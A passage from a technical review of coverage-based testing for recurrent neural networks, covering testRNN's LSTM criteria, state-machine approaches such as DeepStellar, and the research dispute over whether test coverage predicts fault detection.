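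PyFair can also prove that no such case exists, provided that the formulas represent the network exactly and the search exhausts every possible path. A single infeasible LP in DeepConcolic does not include this exhaustive search. If PyFair runs out of time before finishing the search, Huang and colleagues report the result as inconclusive. They acknowledge that the number of paths and the computation needed to solve them still limit exhaustive proofs.

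## Coverage of recurrent networks with testRNN

TestRNN tests long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a widely used type of recurrent network with gates that control what the network remembers from one step of a sequence to the next.

### Inside an LSTM cell

At step t, an LSTM layer combines the current input $x_t$ with its previous output $h_{t-1}$ and its long-term memory $c_{t-1}$, known as the cell state. In their 2021 journal article, Huang and colleagues use the standard equations for this. The layer first calculates its forget gate:

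$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$

The input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ follow the same formula, each with its own weights W and U and its own biases b. So does the new information $n_t$, except that tanh takes the place of σ. The layer then updates its memory:

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * n_t$$

Finally, it calculates its output from the updated memory:

$$h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

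The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1, and ∗ multiplies two vectors element by element. The weights and biases are the same at every step. Despite its name, the forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, so a value near 1 keeps almost all of it. The input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the output.

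A single LSTM unit shows why the order of inputs matters. Suppose its forget gate stays at 0.5 and its input and output gates stay at 1, although real gates vary with the input. If the new information is 0.8 at the first of three steps and zero afterwards, the memory goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, and the final output is tanh(0.2), about 0.20. If the 0.8 arrives at the last step instead, the final output is tanh(0.8), about 0.66.

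Neuron coverage does not capture this difference. With a threshold of 0.5, both sequences cover the unit, one at the first step and the other at the third. A suite with only one of them gets the same coverage rate as a suite with both.

One could instead "unroll" the network, treating each step as a separate layer of a feedforward network. Sequences of different lengths then produce networks with different numbers of layers, so there is no fixed list of test conditions, as Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Cruiser*. The list can also be very short. In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) unrolled a language model with two layers and ten steps and counted each layer at each step as one neuron. At most four inputs covered all 20 neurons at a threshold of 0.5.

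DeepConcolic's LP method doesn't work on LSTMs. An LSTM multiplies gate values by memory values and applies smooth nonlinear functions, so fixing the activation pattern doesn't make it linear. TestRNN therefore creates tests by mutating existing inputs instead of solving for new ones.

### Reducing each step to a number

The output $h_t$ may contain a hundred or more values at every step. TestRNN condenses them into an aggregate by adding up the positive values and the negative values:

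$$\xi_t^{h,+} = \sum_{j:\,h_t(j)>0} h_t(j), \qquad \xi_t^{h,-} = \sum_{j:\,h_t(j)<0} h_t(j), \qquad \xi_t^h = |\xi_t^{h,+} + \xi_t^{h,-}|$$

The change from one step to the next keeps the two sums apart:

$$\Delta\xi_t^h = |\xi_t^{h,+} - \xi_{t-1}^{h,+}| + |\xi_t^{h,-} - \xi_{t-1}^{h,-}|$$

For the forget gate, the tool takes a plain average over the units:

$$\xi_t^{f,avg} = \frac{1}{|f_t|} \sum_j f_t(j)$$

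If the output goes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.3, −0.3), the positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the negative sum from −0.3 to −0.9. The aggregate is 0.5 both times because it is an absolute value, so it misses the shift from mostly positive to mostly negative. The step-to-step change is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which reflects the shift. If two units only swapped values, the aggregate would stay the same and the step-to-step change would be 0.

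TestRNN then rescales these numbers using values from the training set. Min-max scaling, written $N_m$, subtracts the smallest training value and divides by the range. Z-scoring, written $N_z$, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

### Boundary, step-wise and temporal coverage

The tester chooses a window of steps, from $t_1$ to $t_2$, and the three criteria create test conditions within it.

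**Boundary coverage (BC)** requires extreme values at each step:

$$N_m(\xi_t^{f,avg}) \geq \alpha_{max} \quad \text{or} \quad N_m(\xi_t^{f,avg}) \leq \alpha_{min}$$

Each inequality is a separate test condition. A high average means the network keeps almost all of its memory at that step, and a low average means it discards most of it.

**Step-wise coverage (SC)** requires a large change in the output at each step:

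$$N_m(\Delta\xi_t^h) \geq \alpha_{SC}$$

SC is based on the idea that important inputs cause large changes. Huang and colleagues found larger changes at "like", "horrible" and "fun" in a film review than at "movie", "really" and "had".

**Temporal coverage (TC)** requires different patterns over the whole window. It divides the window into w segments, assigns each segment a letter based on its average level, and makes every possible string of letters a test condition.

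All three definitions also work with other gates and with the cell state. The journal article's experiments use the forget gate for BC, the change in output for SC and the aggregate output for TC. The 2019 tool paper by Huang and colleagues has earlier versions under different names:

| Journal article (2021) | Tool paper (2019) | Quantity | Conditions for a 21-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary coverage | Gate coverage | Average forget-gate value | 21 |
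| Step-wise coverage | Cell coverage | Change in output | 21 |
| Temporal coverage | Sequence coverage | Aggregate output | 243 |

The counts assume the journal article's settings, which include only the upper boundary for BC. The tool paper's version instead compares the change in output with a raw threshold of 6, which would mean something different for a network with more units. Its sequence coverage also builds separate strings from the positive and negative sums, which keeps the sign that the later aggregate loses.

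### Turning a curve into a string

Suppose that the aggregate output over ten steps is 2, 4, 7, 9, 6, 5, 4, 2, 4, 5, and that the training set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Dividing the curve into five segments of two steps gives averages of 3, 8, 5.5, 3 and 4.5. (The formula printed in the article adds one value too many in each segment, so this example uses ordinary averages.) The z-scores are −1, 1.5, 0.25, −1 and −0.25.

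The letter a stands for low z-scores (below −0.43), b for medium ones (between −0.43 and 0.43) and c for high ones (above 0.43). These cut points split a normal distribution into three equally likely parts. Written in these letters, the curve becomes acbab.

Three letters in five positions allow 3⁵ = 243 strings. Each test produces exactly one string, so complete temporal coverage takes at least 243 tests, whereas a single test could in principle satisfy all 21 conditions of BC or SC.

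### Whether temporal coverage is the strongest

Huang and colleagues describe BC and SC as weaker than TC under "ideal parameter settings". In the journal article, they define one criterion as weaker than another if every test suite has at least as high a coverage rate on it as on the other. This definition is more demanding than the one Sun and colleagues use for feedforward networks, which concerns only complete coverage.

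Averaging over segments breaks this relation. The four-step segments 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 9, 1, 9 both average 5 and become the letter b. If the outputs are all positive and changes in the training set ranged from 0 to 10, an SC threshold of 0.6 requires a change of at least 6. The second segment satisfies SC because it contains changes of 8, while the first contains no change and does not satisfy it.

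A suite could even reach 100% temporal coverage (TC) with 0% step-wise coverage (SC). With the same mean and standard deviation as before, constant levels of 4, 5 and 6 are encoded as a, b and c. Curves that hold one of these levels throughout each segment can produce all 243 strings, but they never change by more than 2, which is too little to satisfy any SC condition.

Boundary coverage (BC) can differ from temporal coverage because it uses forget-gate averages rather than strings derived from the outputs. Suppose a single unit's memory stays at 0.4. A forget gate of 0.9 retains 0.36, so 0.04 of new information keeps the memory constant. A forget gate of 0.5 retains 0.2, so 0.2 of new information is needed. If the output gate is also the same in both cases, the outputs are identical at every step, and so are the strings. But if forget-gate averages ranged from 0 to 1 in training, only the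 first case meets a BC threshold of 0.8.

Finer settings would bring TC closer to the ideal, but the number of conditions grows exponentially. With a three-letter alphabet, using one letter for each step of a 21-step window gives 3²¹, or about 10.5 billion, possible strings. Three letters would still be too few to distinguish a jump of 2 from a jump of 6.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the relations may fail under practical settings. They do fail in Berthier and colleagues' example run on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. After 10,000 tests, TC was 98%, BC 71% and SC 43%, so TC, supposedly the strongest criterion, was the easiest to satisfy. The tutorial says the run uses the genetic algorithm, but the command selects random mutation. According to the log, the tests had satisfied all requirements after 2,000 tests, when SC was at 24%.

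### Mutation and targeted search

TestRNN begins with a set of seeds, usually training inputs. It repeatedly picks an input, mutates it, adds the result to the suite, and records the original seed. It favours inputs that are close to satisfying an unmet condition or that have already led to an error.

Random mutation adds random noise to images and video. For text, it replaces words with synonyms or inserts, swaps and deletes words. For molecules, it rewrites the chemical formula as a different string that represents the same molecule.

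When random mutation no longer raises coverage, the tool switches to a targeted search, which Huang and colleagues call a genetic algorithm:

1. It starts with the existing test that is closest to satisfying an unmet condition.
2. It ranks the current tests by their distance from the condition and keeps the best few.
3. It makes several random mutants of each and adds them to the tests it kept.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a test satisfies the condition or the search reaches a maximum number of rounds.

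For upper-boundary and step-wise coverage, the distance is the amount by which a test falls short of the threshold:

$$J_{BC}(x) = \alpha_{max} - N_m(\xi_t^{f,avg}), \qquad J_{SC}(x) = \alpha_{SC} - N_m(\Delta\xi_t^h)$$

For temporal coverage, it is the sum of the distances from each segment's z-score to the range of the desired letter. Suppose the target is bbcca and the current test is the curve above, whose string is acbab. The first z-score, −1, is 0.57 below the range for b, and the other four are 1.07, 0.18, 1.43 and 0.18 away from theirs. The total is 3.43, and the condition is satisfied when it reaches zero.

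Genetic algorithms usually also combine parts of two parents, a step called crossover. TestRNN omits crossover because splicing two reviews or two molecular formulas could produce nonsense. It only mutates inputs at random, keeps the best results, and repeats.

The targeted search departs from the 2019 tool paper, which did not use the criteria as targets, in order to prevent "gaming against criteria". That paper cites advice by Chilenski and Miller, who wrote about MC/DC in 1994. When a search targets a criterion, a high coverage rate shows that the search worked but is not independent evidence that the tests are thorough.

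Like DeepConcolic, testRNN has a distance-based oracle, which compares each test with its seed. The distance is Euclidean for images and video, and roughly the share of words changed for text. The molecules need no distance limit, because two strings for the same molecule should always get the same prediction. This oracle is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on similar inputs having the same correct answer.

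### Four networks

Huang and colleagues evaluated testRNN on four networks:

| Network | Task | One step | Window | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | A row of pixels | 4–24 | 98.7% |
| IMDB | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | A word | 400–500 | 86.2% |
| Lipophilicity | Predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat | A symbol in its formula | 60–80 | Average error 0.63 |
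| UCF101 | Recognise human actions in video | A frame | 1–11 | 88.6% |

The average error for Lipophilicity is a root mean square error, because the network predicts a number instead of a class. With five segments, each letter for an IMDB review represents about 20 words, so averaging could hide the effect of a single "not".

One experiment used class labels to represent a network's different functions. It generated 5,000 MNIST tests from 100 seeds, which were either all of one digit or spread over all ten. With one digit, neuron coverage was 93%, while the three LSTM criteria were lower, with BC at 10%, SC at 43% and TC at 38%. With ten digits, BC rose to 95%, SC to 86% and TC to 79%. On UCF101, neuron coverage was 100% in both cases, but BC and SC rose from 0% to 58%.

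This is a better test than the earlier experiment on SS coverage, in which the number of images grew with the number of digits. Here the suites were the same size, so the increase can't come from having more tests. The LSTM criteria therefore respond to variety that neuron coverage misses. However, a tester can check whether a suite contains all ten digits just by counting the labels. The criteria would be more useful if they also detected missing variety within a class.

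Huang and colleagues also built suites for neuron-level criteria and removed every test that didn't add coverage. On MNIST, the suite with 100% neuron coverage achieved only 10% BC, 0% SC and 10% TC. They conclude that the new criteria capture behaviour the old ones miss. However, removing redundant tests exaggerates the gap, because a few tests are enough for full neuron coverage and a small suite cannot contain many of the 243 temporal patterns.

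### Random against targeted mutation

The most informative experiment compared random and targeted mutation with the same number of tests. The results are averages over five runs:

| Network and number of tests | Method | BC, SC, TC | Adversarial tests | Seeds that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 | Random | 57%, 52%, 66% | 226 | 18 |
| | Targeted | 100%, 100%, 79% | 244 | 32 |
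| IMDB, 10,000 | Random | 84%, 40%, 77% | 308 | 88 |
| | Targeted | 100%, 58%, 82% | 367 | 97 |
| Lipophilicity, 2,000 | Random | 95%, 100%, 91% | 812 | 190 |
| | Targeted | 100%, 100%, 95% | 834 | 194 |
| UCF101, 10,000 | Random | 82%, 90%, 31% | 3,613 | 112 |
| | Targeted | 100%, 100%, 66% | 4,201 | 156 |

The SS coverage experiments lacked this kind of control. Targeted mutation found more adversarial tests on all four networks, but the increase was small compared with that in coverage. On MNIST, BC and SC almost doubled while the number of adversarial tests rose by 8%. The article reports no spread across the five runs, so a difference of 18 tests could be due to chance. The number of seeds that led to errors rose more clearly, from 18 to 32, which suggests that targeted mutation found errors from a wider range of seeds.

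Distance from the seeds may explain part of the gain. The adversarial tests from the targeted search were on average 27% further from their seeds than those from random mutation on MNIST, and 21% further on UCF101. Larger changes are more likely to alter a label whether or not they raise coverage. On IMDB the average distance fell, so distance can't explain the 19% gain there.

The reported distances are also puzzling because the average for adversarial tests exceeds the oracle's limit on MNIST, IMDB and UCF101. For MNIST, the limit is 0.01 and the average is above 1. The limits and averages may be in different units, but readers can't tell from the printed figures how strict the oracle was.

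### Comparing networks and detecting hidden triggers

Huang and colleagues suggest using testRNN to choose the more robust of two networks. They trained two networks for each task and generated tests until both reached the same temporal coverage. For Lipophilicity, 37.1% of one network's tests were adversarial, compared with 1.0% of the other's. The IMDB result was less clear. The first network had a lower share of adversarial tests (3.9% against 4.7%), but they came from 138 seeds, compared with 68 for the second. The seed counts are not a fair comparison because the first network needed 5,841 tests to reach the coverage target and the second needed 1,575.

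In another experiment, the researchers trained a digit classifier with a backdoor, or hidden trigger. It labelled ordinary images with 98.7% accuracy but gave the attacker's label to every image containing the trigger. They measured coverage on the training images of one digit, then added either clean or triggered images. Clean images did not change the network's coverage. Triggered images raised SC from 18% to 25% for the digit 0 and from 18% to 21% for the digits 6 and 9. They also raised TC by two or three percentage points but did not change BC.

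These increases are small. The percentages fit a list of 28 conditions, one per image row, so triggered images added only one or two rows to SC. In an untampered network, triggered images added no more coverage than clean ones. The experiment shows that the criteria can be sensitive to a trigger, but the researchers already knew which images contained it. A tester who didn't know would have to find such images before they could affect coverage.

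The article compares testRNN with gradient-based attacks by measuring how much their adversarial tests vary in direction from the seed. A score of −1 means that all the tests move in the same direction, and scores nearer to zero mean more variety. For one MNIST seed, testRNN scored −0.28 and the attack −0.60, and a second seed gave similar results. But testRNN adds random noise, which spreads in many directions, while an attack follows the gradient. Without a score for random noise alone, the comparison doesn't show that coverage increased the variety.

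Huang and colleagues also count how often 2,000 tests satisfied each condition, to help users understand a network. For MNIST, the output changed most while the network read rows that contained part of the digit, and less towards the bottom of the image. They infer that the top half is usually enough to recognise a digit. Blanking out the lower rows would test this directly.

### Networks as state machines

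DeepCruiser, by Du and colleagues, instead starts by building a simplified model of the recurrent network. It runs training sequences through the network and records the network's internal state, a long vector, at every step. As in DeepConcolic's feature criteria, it uses principal component analysis to reduce each vector to a few dimensions. It then divides each dimension into equal intervals, which together form a grid. All states in the same cell count as one abstract state, so a sequence becomes a path from cell to cell.

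DeepCruiser also records the probability of each move between cells for each type of input. *DeepStellar*, its 2019 successor by Du, Xie and colleagues, simplifies this to a Markov chain, in which the probability of a move depends only on the current cell. Basic state coverage is the share of cells visited in training that the tests also visit, and basic transition coverage is the same share for moves between cells. Other criteria give more weight to common cells or moves, or count cells just outside those visited in training.

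One of their examples has four states, $s_0$ to $s_3$, and six moves: from $s_0$ to $s_1$, from $s_1$ to each of the four states, and from $s_3$ to itself. A test that goes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ to $s_2$ achieves 75% state coverage and 33% transition coverage. Transition coverage measures only two steps at a time, so tests can cover the moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and from $s_1$ to $s_3$ even if no test makes them in succession. Temporal coverage records a pattern over more steps, but only for a single number.

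The size of the grid strongly affects the results. The DeepCruiser experiments tested Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. The model of this network had 553 states with three directions divided into ten intervals each, and 263,106 with 100 intervals each. Starting from 100 recordings, twelve hours of testing raised state coverage from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarse grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the fine one. The experiments did not include a random search for comparison.

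DeepStellar's experiments did include one. On an LSTM for MNIST, each method ran for six hours from the same 100 seeds:

| Method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| Neuron coverage on the unrolled network | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

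Test generation guided by state coverage found almost 40 times as many adversarial tests as random search, even though random search had higher transition coverage. On a second network with a different type of recurrent cell, the guided search found only 3.5 times as many. The guided methods also keep mutants that add coverage and mutate them again, which may produce tests further from the seeds.

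Huang and colleagues obtained very different numbers when they compared DeepStellar with testRNN on MNIST. They generated 100,000 tests from 100 seeds with each method. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial tests when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions. TestRNN found 1,778 with random mutation and 1,830 with targeted mutation. Targeted mutation raised coverage to 100% on all three of testRNN's criteria, from 57% for BC, 67% for SC and 70% for TC, but found only 52 more adversarial tests than random mutation, an increase of 3%.

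Coverage guidance had a large advantage in DeepStellar's own experiment, but in the second comparison unguided mutation found more errors than either form of DeepStellar guidance. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because one experiment fixes the running time and the other fixes the number of tests, and the networks and oracles may also differ.

The journal article also claims that testRNN's tests do well on DeepStellar's criteria, but that DeepStellar's tests do not do well on testRNN's. TestRNN's targeted suite achieved 78% state coverage and 64% transition coverage, while DeepStellar's suites reached at most 10% BC, 24% SC and 20% TC. However, the researchers had again removed tests that did not add coverage on the target criteria. DeepStellar's trimmed suites scored lower on all three testRNN criteria than the 100 seeds they started from, so the trimming accounts for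 some of the gap.

Huang and colleagues object that nobody knows how faithfully a Markov chain represents the original network. The same objection applies to testRNN, which reduces an entire vector to one number. DeepStellar's experiments show how much the choice of model matters. When similarity between paths was used to detect adversarial speech recordings, the best grid, which divided three directions into ten intervals, scored 89%, where 50% is chance. Dividing the same directions into 80 intervals reduced the score to 50%.

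### RNN-Test and direct attacks on the memory

Many recurrent networks produce a sequence rather than a single label, so a changed label can't serve as the oracle. RNN-Test, from Tsinghua University and Huawei, measures the drop in performance instead. In speech recognition, for example, it uses the share of words the network gets wrong.

RNN-Test bases its search on the equation $h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$, in which a larger cell state $c_t$ normally leads to a larger output $h_t$. It uses gradients to look for an input that increases the cell state and the previous output while decreasing the current output. This is meant to put the network into an unusual internal condition in which it is more likely to make mistakes.

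RNN-Test can combine this search with two coverage criteria. Hidden-state coverage counts the output units that have the largest value in their layer at some step. Read literally, the printed formula gives every test suite the same rate, because each output vector has one largest value, barring ties. To be useful, the formula would have to pool results across inputs. Cell-state coverage divides the possible memory values into five ranges and measures how many units fall into each.

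On an LSTM for MNIST, RNN-Test found adversarial inputs for 348 of 500 images, or 69.6%. Guo and colleagues compare this with 63 adversarial tests out of 2,000, or 3.15%, in an earlier version of the testRNN article, although the networks were different. RNN-Test also moves on to the next image as soon as it succeeds, whereas testRNN generates many tests for coverage. In the same early version, random mutation produced 26 adversarial tests, so targeting more than doubled the number, but the targeted tests were almost four times as far from their seeds.

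A more useful experiment isolates the effect of coverage guidance. Guo and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech with FGSM alone, which reduced performance on 90% of inputs. Adding neuron coverage or either of the new criteria, hidden-state and cell-state coverage, as a second goal did not change this rate. On a language model, both new criteria made the attack somewhat more damaging, but on a spelling corrector, cell-state coverage lowered the success rate from 73.6% to 70.8%. When coverage was the only goal, the new criteria succeeded on 40% and 55% of DeepSpeech inputs, compared with 10% for neuron coverage. The new criteria are therefore better search goals than neuron coverage but add little to an already effective attack.

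### Later work on networks with memory

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the group behind DeepStellar, also uses state machines but measures robustness instead of coverage. It builds a probabilistic model of a recurrent network and refines the model step by step until it is precise enough to estimate robustness. On networks trained on three language datasets, this method produced an accurate model more efficiently than random refinement. *Marble* therefore addresses how well the simplified model matches the network, a question that coverage on a Markov chain leaves open.

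*DeepCover* (2024) bases coverage on a state machine extracted from the network, which it also uses to predict errors while the network is running. It tests statistically whether coverage is related to a test suite's success in finding defects, and applies the same test to DeepStellar's criteria.

Researchers have also developed coverage criteria for deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose a series of actions. The 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues, a different group from the developers of RNN-Test, lists criteria for the situations such a network encounters, the actions it takes and combinations of the two. Some adapt the boundary and k-multisection ideas from *DeepGauge*. The survey also covers criteria for Transformers.

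## What it would mean for coverage to track defects

Experiments on coverage criteria usually report a coverage rate next to a number of adversarial examples, and researchers draw different conclusions from the pair. Some treat coverage as a measure of how good a test suite is. Others use it to guide a test generator, or expect a network to be more robust once developers have tested or retrained it to high coverage. These are separate claims, and each needs its own experiment:

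| Claim | What to compare | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Suites with higher coverage reveal more failures | Many suites with different coverage rates | Number of tests and where they come from |
| Guiding generation by coverage finds more failures | One generator with and without coverage feedback | Seeds, mutations, oracle and computation |
| High coverage makes a network more robust | Copies of a network retrained on inputs chosen for coverage or at random | Number of inputs and the later attacks or test data |

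Even if suites with higher coverage reveal more failures, using coverage to guide test generation may not be worth the computation. If solving for one new test takes as long as running 1,000 random mutants, the mutants may find more failures.

Using coverage to guide test generation can also help find defects when coverage is a poor measure of them. For example, guidance might work because it produces tests further from their seeds, even if coverage is unrelated to the number of wrong answers across suites of ordinary images.

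Developers have to retrain a network to make it more robust, because testing alone doesn't change it. Retraining on randomly chosen failures might work just as well as retraining on failures found through coverage. Coverage-guided tests might also help when they reveal no failures, since varied training inputs can be useful even if the network already labels them correctly. The measured improvement also depends on which attack researchers use after retraining. Huang and colleagues note that retraining on coverage-guided tests may not protect a network from gradient-based attacks, and that retraining on gradient-based attacks may not protect it from coverage-guided tests.

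### What counts as a defect

Software engineers distinguish a fault, such as a mistyped line of code, from a failure, the wrong result it causes. Guo and colleagues define an error in a neural network as an output that deviates from the one expected for a given input. This definition describes a failure and does not specify its cause.

The simplest defect is a wrong answer on a natural input. A digit classifier with 98.7% accuracy gets about 130 of the 10,000 MNIST test images wrong, and developers who accepted that accuracy also accepted failures of this kind. They may still want to know whether most of the 130 images share a feature, such as a bar through a 7.

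An adversarial example is a failure only if the network is supposed to give the same label to every input within the chosen distance, and the example may never occur in use. Chen and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of inputs that an attack has altered and the share that the network mislabels. These shares can differ because the network can label an altered image correctly or mislabel an unaltered one.

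A backdoor is closer to an ordinary bug, because someone put it there and it causes every failure that involves the trigger. A tester with 1,000 images containing the trigger could report hundreds of failures, but there would be only one defect to remove.

Researchers can also create a defect at a known location by changing a weight. In the running example, suppose they change the weight from $n_{2,3}$ to $n_{3,2}$ from −5 to 5. On the input (0, 1), the value of $n_{3,2}$ rises from −2 to 8. On (0, −1), it stays at 12 because $n_{2,3}$ is inactive. Only a test that activates $n_{2,3}$ can reveal the change, which is the reasoning behind neuron coverage. But training does not produce errors by altering one weight in a correct network. Nobody knows whether the original −5 was right, so the changed network may behave differently without being worse.

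When a network has learned an error, there is often no single faulty number to find. Suppose the example network could label (0, 1) correctly only if $n_{3,2}$ were on. Its value there is 3 − 5 = −2. A developer could raise the weight of 3 to 6, raise the weight of −5 to −2, or raise the bias from 0 to 3. Each change brings the value to 1 and corrects the failure. On the input (0, 2), however, changing either weight turns the neuron on with a value of 2, while changing the bias leaves it off at −1. The developer cannot tell from the failure on (0, 1) which of the three numbers was wrong. Some repair methods look for the parts of a network responsible for a mistake and adjust or retrain them, but in 2021 Huang and colleagues knew of none for recurrent networks.

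Many failures can also share one cause. If the training set contains no stop signs in snow, the network may misread thousands of snowy signs. In testRNN's experiment on MNIST, random mutation found about 13 adversarial tests per seed, and targeted mutation about 8, counting only seeds that produced at least one. Tests from the same seed are often small variations of one mistake, although different seeds can share a cause too. Counting failures would rank 200 variations of one ambiguous digit above 20 unrelated mistakes, even though the 20 mistakes would give developers more to fix.

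### How suite size misleads

Larger suites reveal more failures and achieve higher coverage, so the two can rise together without having anything to do with each other. Suppose that a network gets 5% of inputs wrong and that 1% of inputs satisfy any given test condition. Suppose also that the network is no more likely to fail on those inputs than on others. Random suites would then have these averages:

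| Tests in the suite | Failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | almost 100% |

If a researcher pools equal numbers of suites of each size, the correlation between coverage and failures is about 0.8, although coverage contains no information about errors beyond the size of the suite. Among suites of the same size, the correlation is zero. For example, some suites of 100 tests reveal two failures and others eight, but those with eight do not tend to have higher coverage.

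Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network. A suite of 5,000 images had k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

However, keeping suite size equal can hide a real relationship between coverage and failures. If a network gets 1% of ordinary images wrong, most random suites of 1,000 images contain between 4 and 16 failures. This leaves little difference in failure rate for coverage to predict. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason correlations were weaker in suites without adversarial images.

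### The same dispute about ordinary software

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs with up to 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the developers' own tests. To measure fault detection, they used a tool that makes small changes to a program, such as negating a branch condition. Each changed copy is called a mutant, and a suite detects it if at least one test fails.

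Without controlling for suite size, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95. Comparing suites of the same size always lowered the correlation. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.

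Stricter criteria did no better, since statement coverage, decision coverage and a close relative of MC/DC ranked the suites in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can help identify undertested code but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective. They also suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily improving quality. But their suites rarely reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found coverage to be related to effectiveness only at high levels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the complete MC/DC that aviation requires.

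In the same year, Gopinath and others reached the opposite conclusion from 250 Java programs. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants detected, and suite size did not improve the prediction. Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote a paper about the contradiction, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues against comparing random suites of a fixed size.

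One objection to holding suite size constant is that it may remove some of the real effect of coverage. Developers may write extra tests to raise coverage, and those tests may then find more faults. The larger suite would then be part of how coverage helps. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether this happened.

Another objection is that when the outcome is whether a suite detects one particular fault, even a perfect predictor cannot reach a correlation of 1. The maximum is about 0.8 if half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 if 10% or 90% do. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect a real fault, so random suites containing a tenth of the tests detected it 91% of the time. The highest possible correlation was therefore 0.56, which a reader might mistake for a moderate relationship. This objection matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share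 of many mutants that each suite detected.

Chen, Gopinath and their co-authors instead built suites one test at a time, keeping only tests that raised coverage, and compared them with random suites of the same size. Across 231 real faults in Java programs, the suites built for coverage were more likely on average to detect the fault. This supports using coverage to choose tests, but the correlation between coverage and fault detection could still be weak among random suites of equal size, because their coverage may vary too little to show an effect.

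Generating tests to satisfy a coverage criterion, as DeepConcolic does, differs from choosing among tests that developers have written. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues note that powerful generators make it tempting to generate tests this way in fields such as avionics, where standards require structural coverage.

For generated tests, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues recommend giving each method the same generation budget rather than counting tests. TestRNN's comparison of random and targeted mutation instead used suites with equal numbers of tests. In the published algorithm, the targeted search tries several mutants for each one it adds to the suite, and the network has to process the rejected mutants too, so the test count understates the computation used. Comparing equal numbers of tests makes sense if people have to label every test,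 but computation is the better basis if the oracle is automatic.

### Debug testing and operational testing

By 2021, other researchers had reported weak links between coverage and adversarial examples in neural networks. Huang and colleagues replied in the testRNN article that this was not surprising, because adversarial examples are only one type of defect and a criterion need not correlate strongly with them. In their view, coverage should help testers find diverse and natural failures, so that fixing them improves reliability in use as much as possible. They cite a Microsoft testing guide for the view that a program with high coverage is less likely to contain undetected defects, but the results of Inozemtseva and Holmes weaken that inference.

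The reply relies on the distinction between debug testing and operational testing that Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) draw in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*. Debug testing looks for defects so that developers can remove them. Operational testing assesses how reliable the software already is, using tests sampled at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will meet in use. Huang and colleagues class coverage-guided testing as debug testing, as do Strigini and Pizza (1998) in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*.

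A network that fails on 1% of inputs in use would pass all of 300 tests drawn at random from its operational profile only about 5% of the time. If a network passes all 300, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. They cannot make this calculation for 300 tests chosen for coverage, because those tests do not represent the inputs the network will meet.

Debug testing can still improve reliability if it finds the failures that matter. In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compare methods by how reliable a program is after developers have fixed every failure the tests revealed. Suppose one mistake affects 1 in 100 inputs in use and ten others each affect 1 in a million. Fixing the ten rare mistakes lowers the failure rate by 0.001 percentage points, while fixing the common one lowers it by 1 percentage point. This is why Huang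 and colleagues want failures to be natural as well as diverse. They point out that diversity alone is easy to achieve by choosing inputs as far apart as possible.

### Whether an experiment could refute the reply

Part of the reply is true by definition, because one of the measures of diversity that Huang and colleagues use is coverage itself. They call a test set more diverse if it achieves higher coverage on more criteria, so no experiment could show that raising coverage fails to increase diversity in this sense. Their other measures, the number of different labels and the spread of directions from the seed, do not have this problem.

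The article is also inconsistent about adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues treat them as a proxy for the effectiveness of their criteria, and they conclude from their test generation results that the criteria have a "strong bug finding ability". By the same reasoning, finding no more adversarial examples than random testing should count against a criterion.

The evidence that coverage leads to natural failures is mixed. Huang and colleagues treat closeness to the seed as a sign that a test is natural. For two MNIST seeds, testRNN's adversarial examples were about half as far from the seed as those from DeepStellar or a gradient-based attack. But the methods also differ in ways other than their use of coverage. In the comparison of targeted with random mutation on MNIST, the failures from targeted mutation came from more seeds but lay further from them, so they were more diverse but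 less natural.

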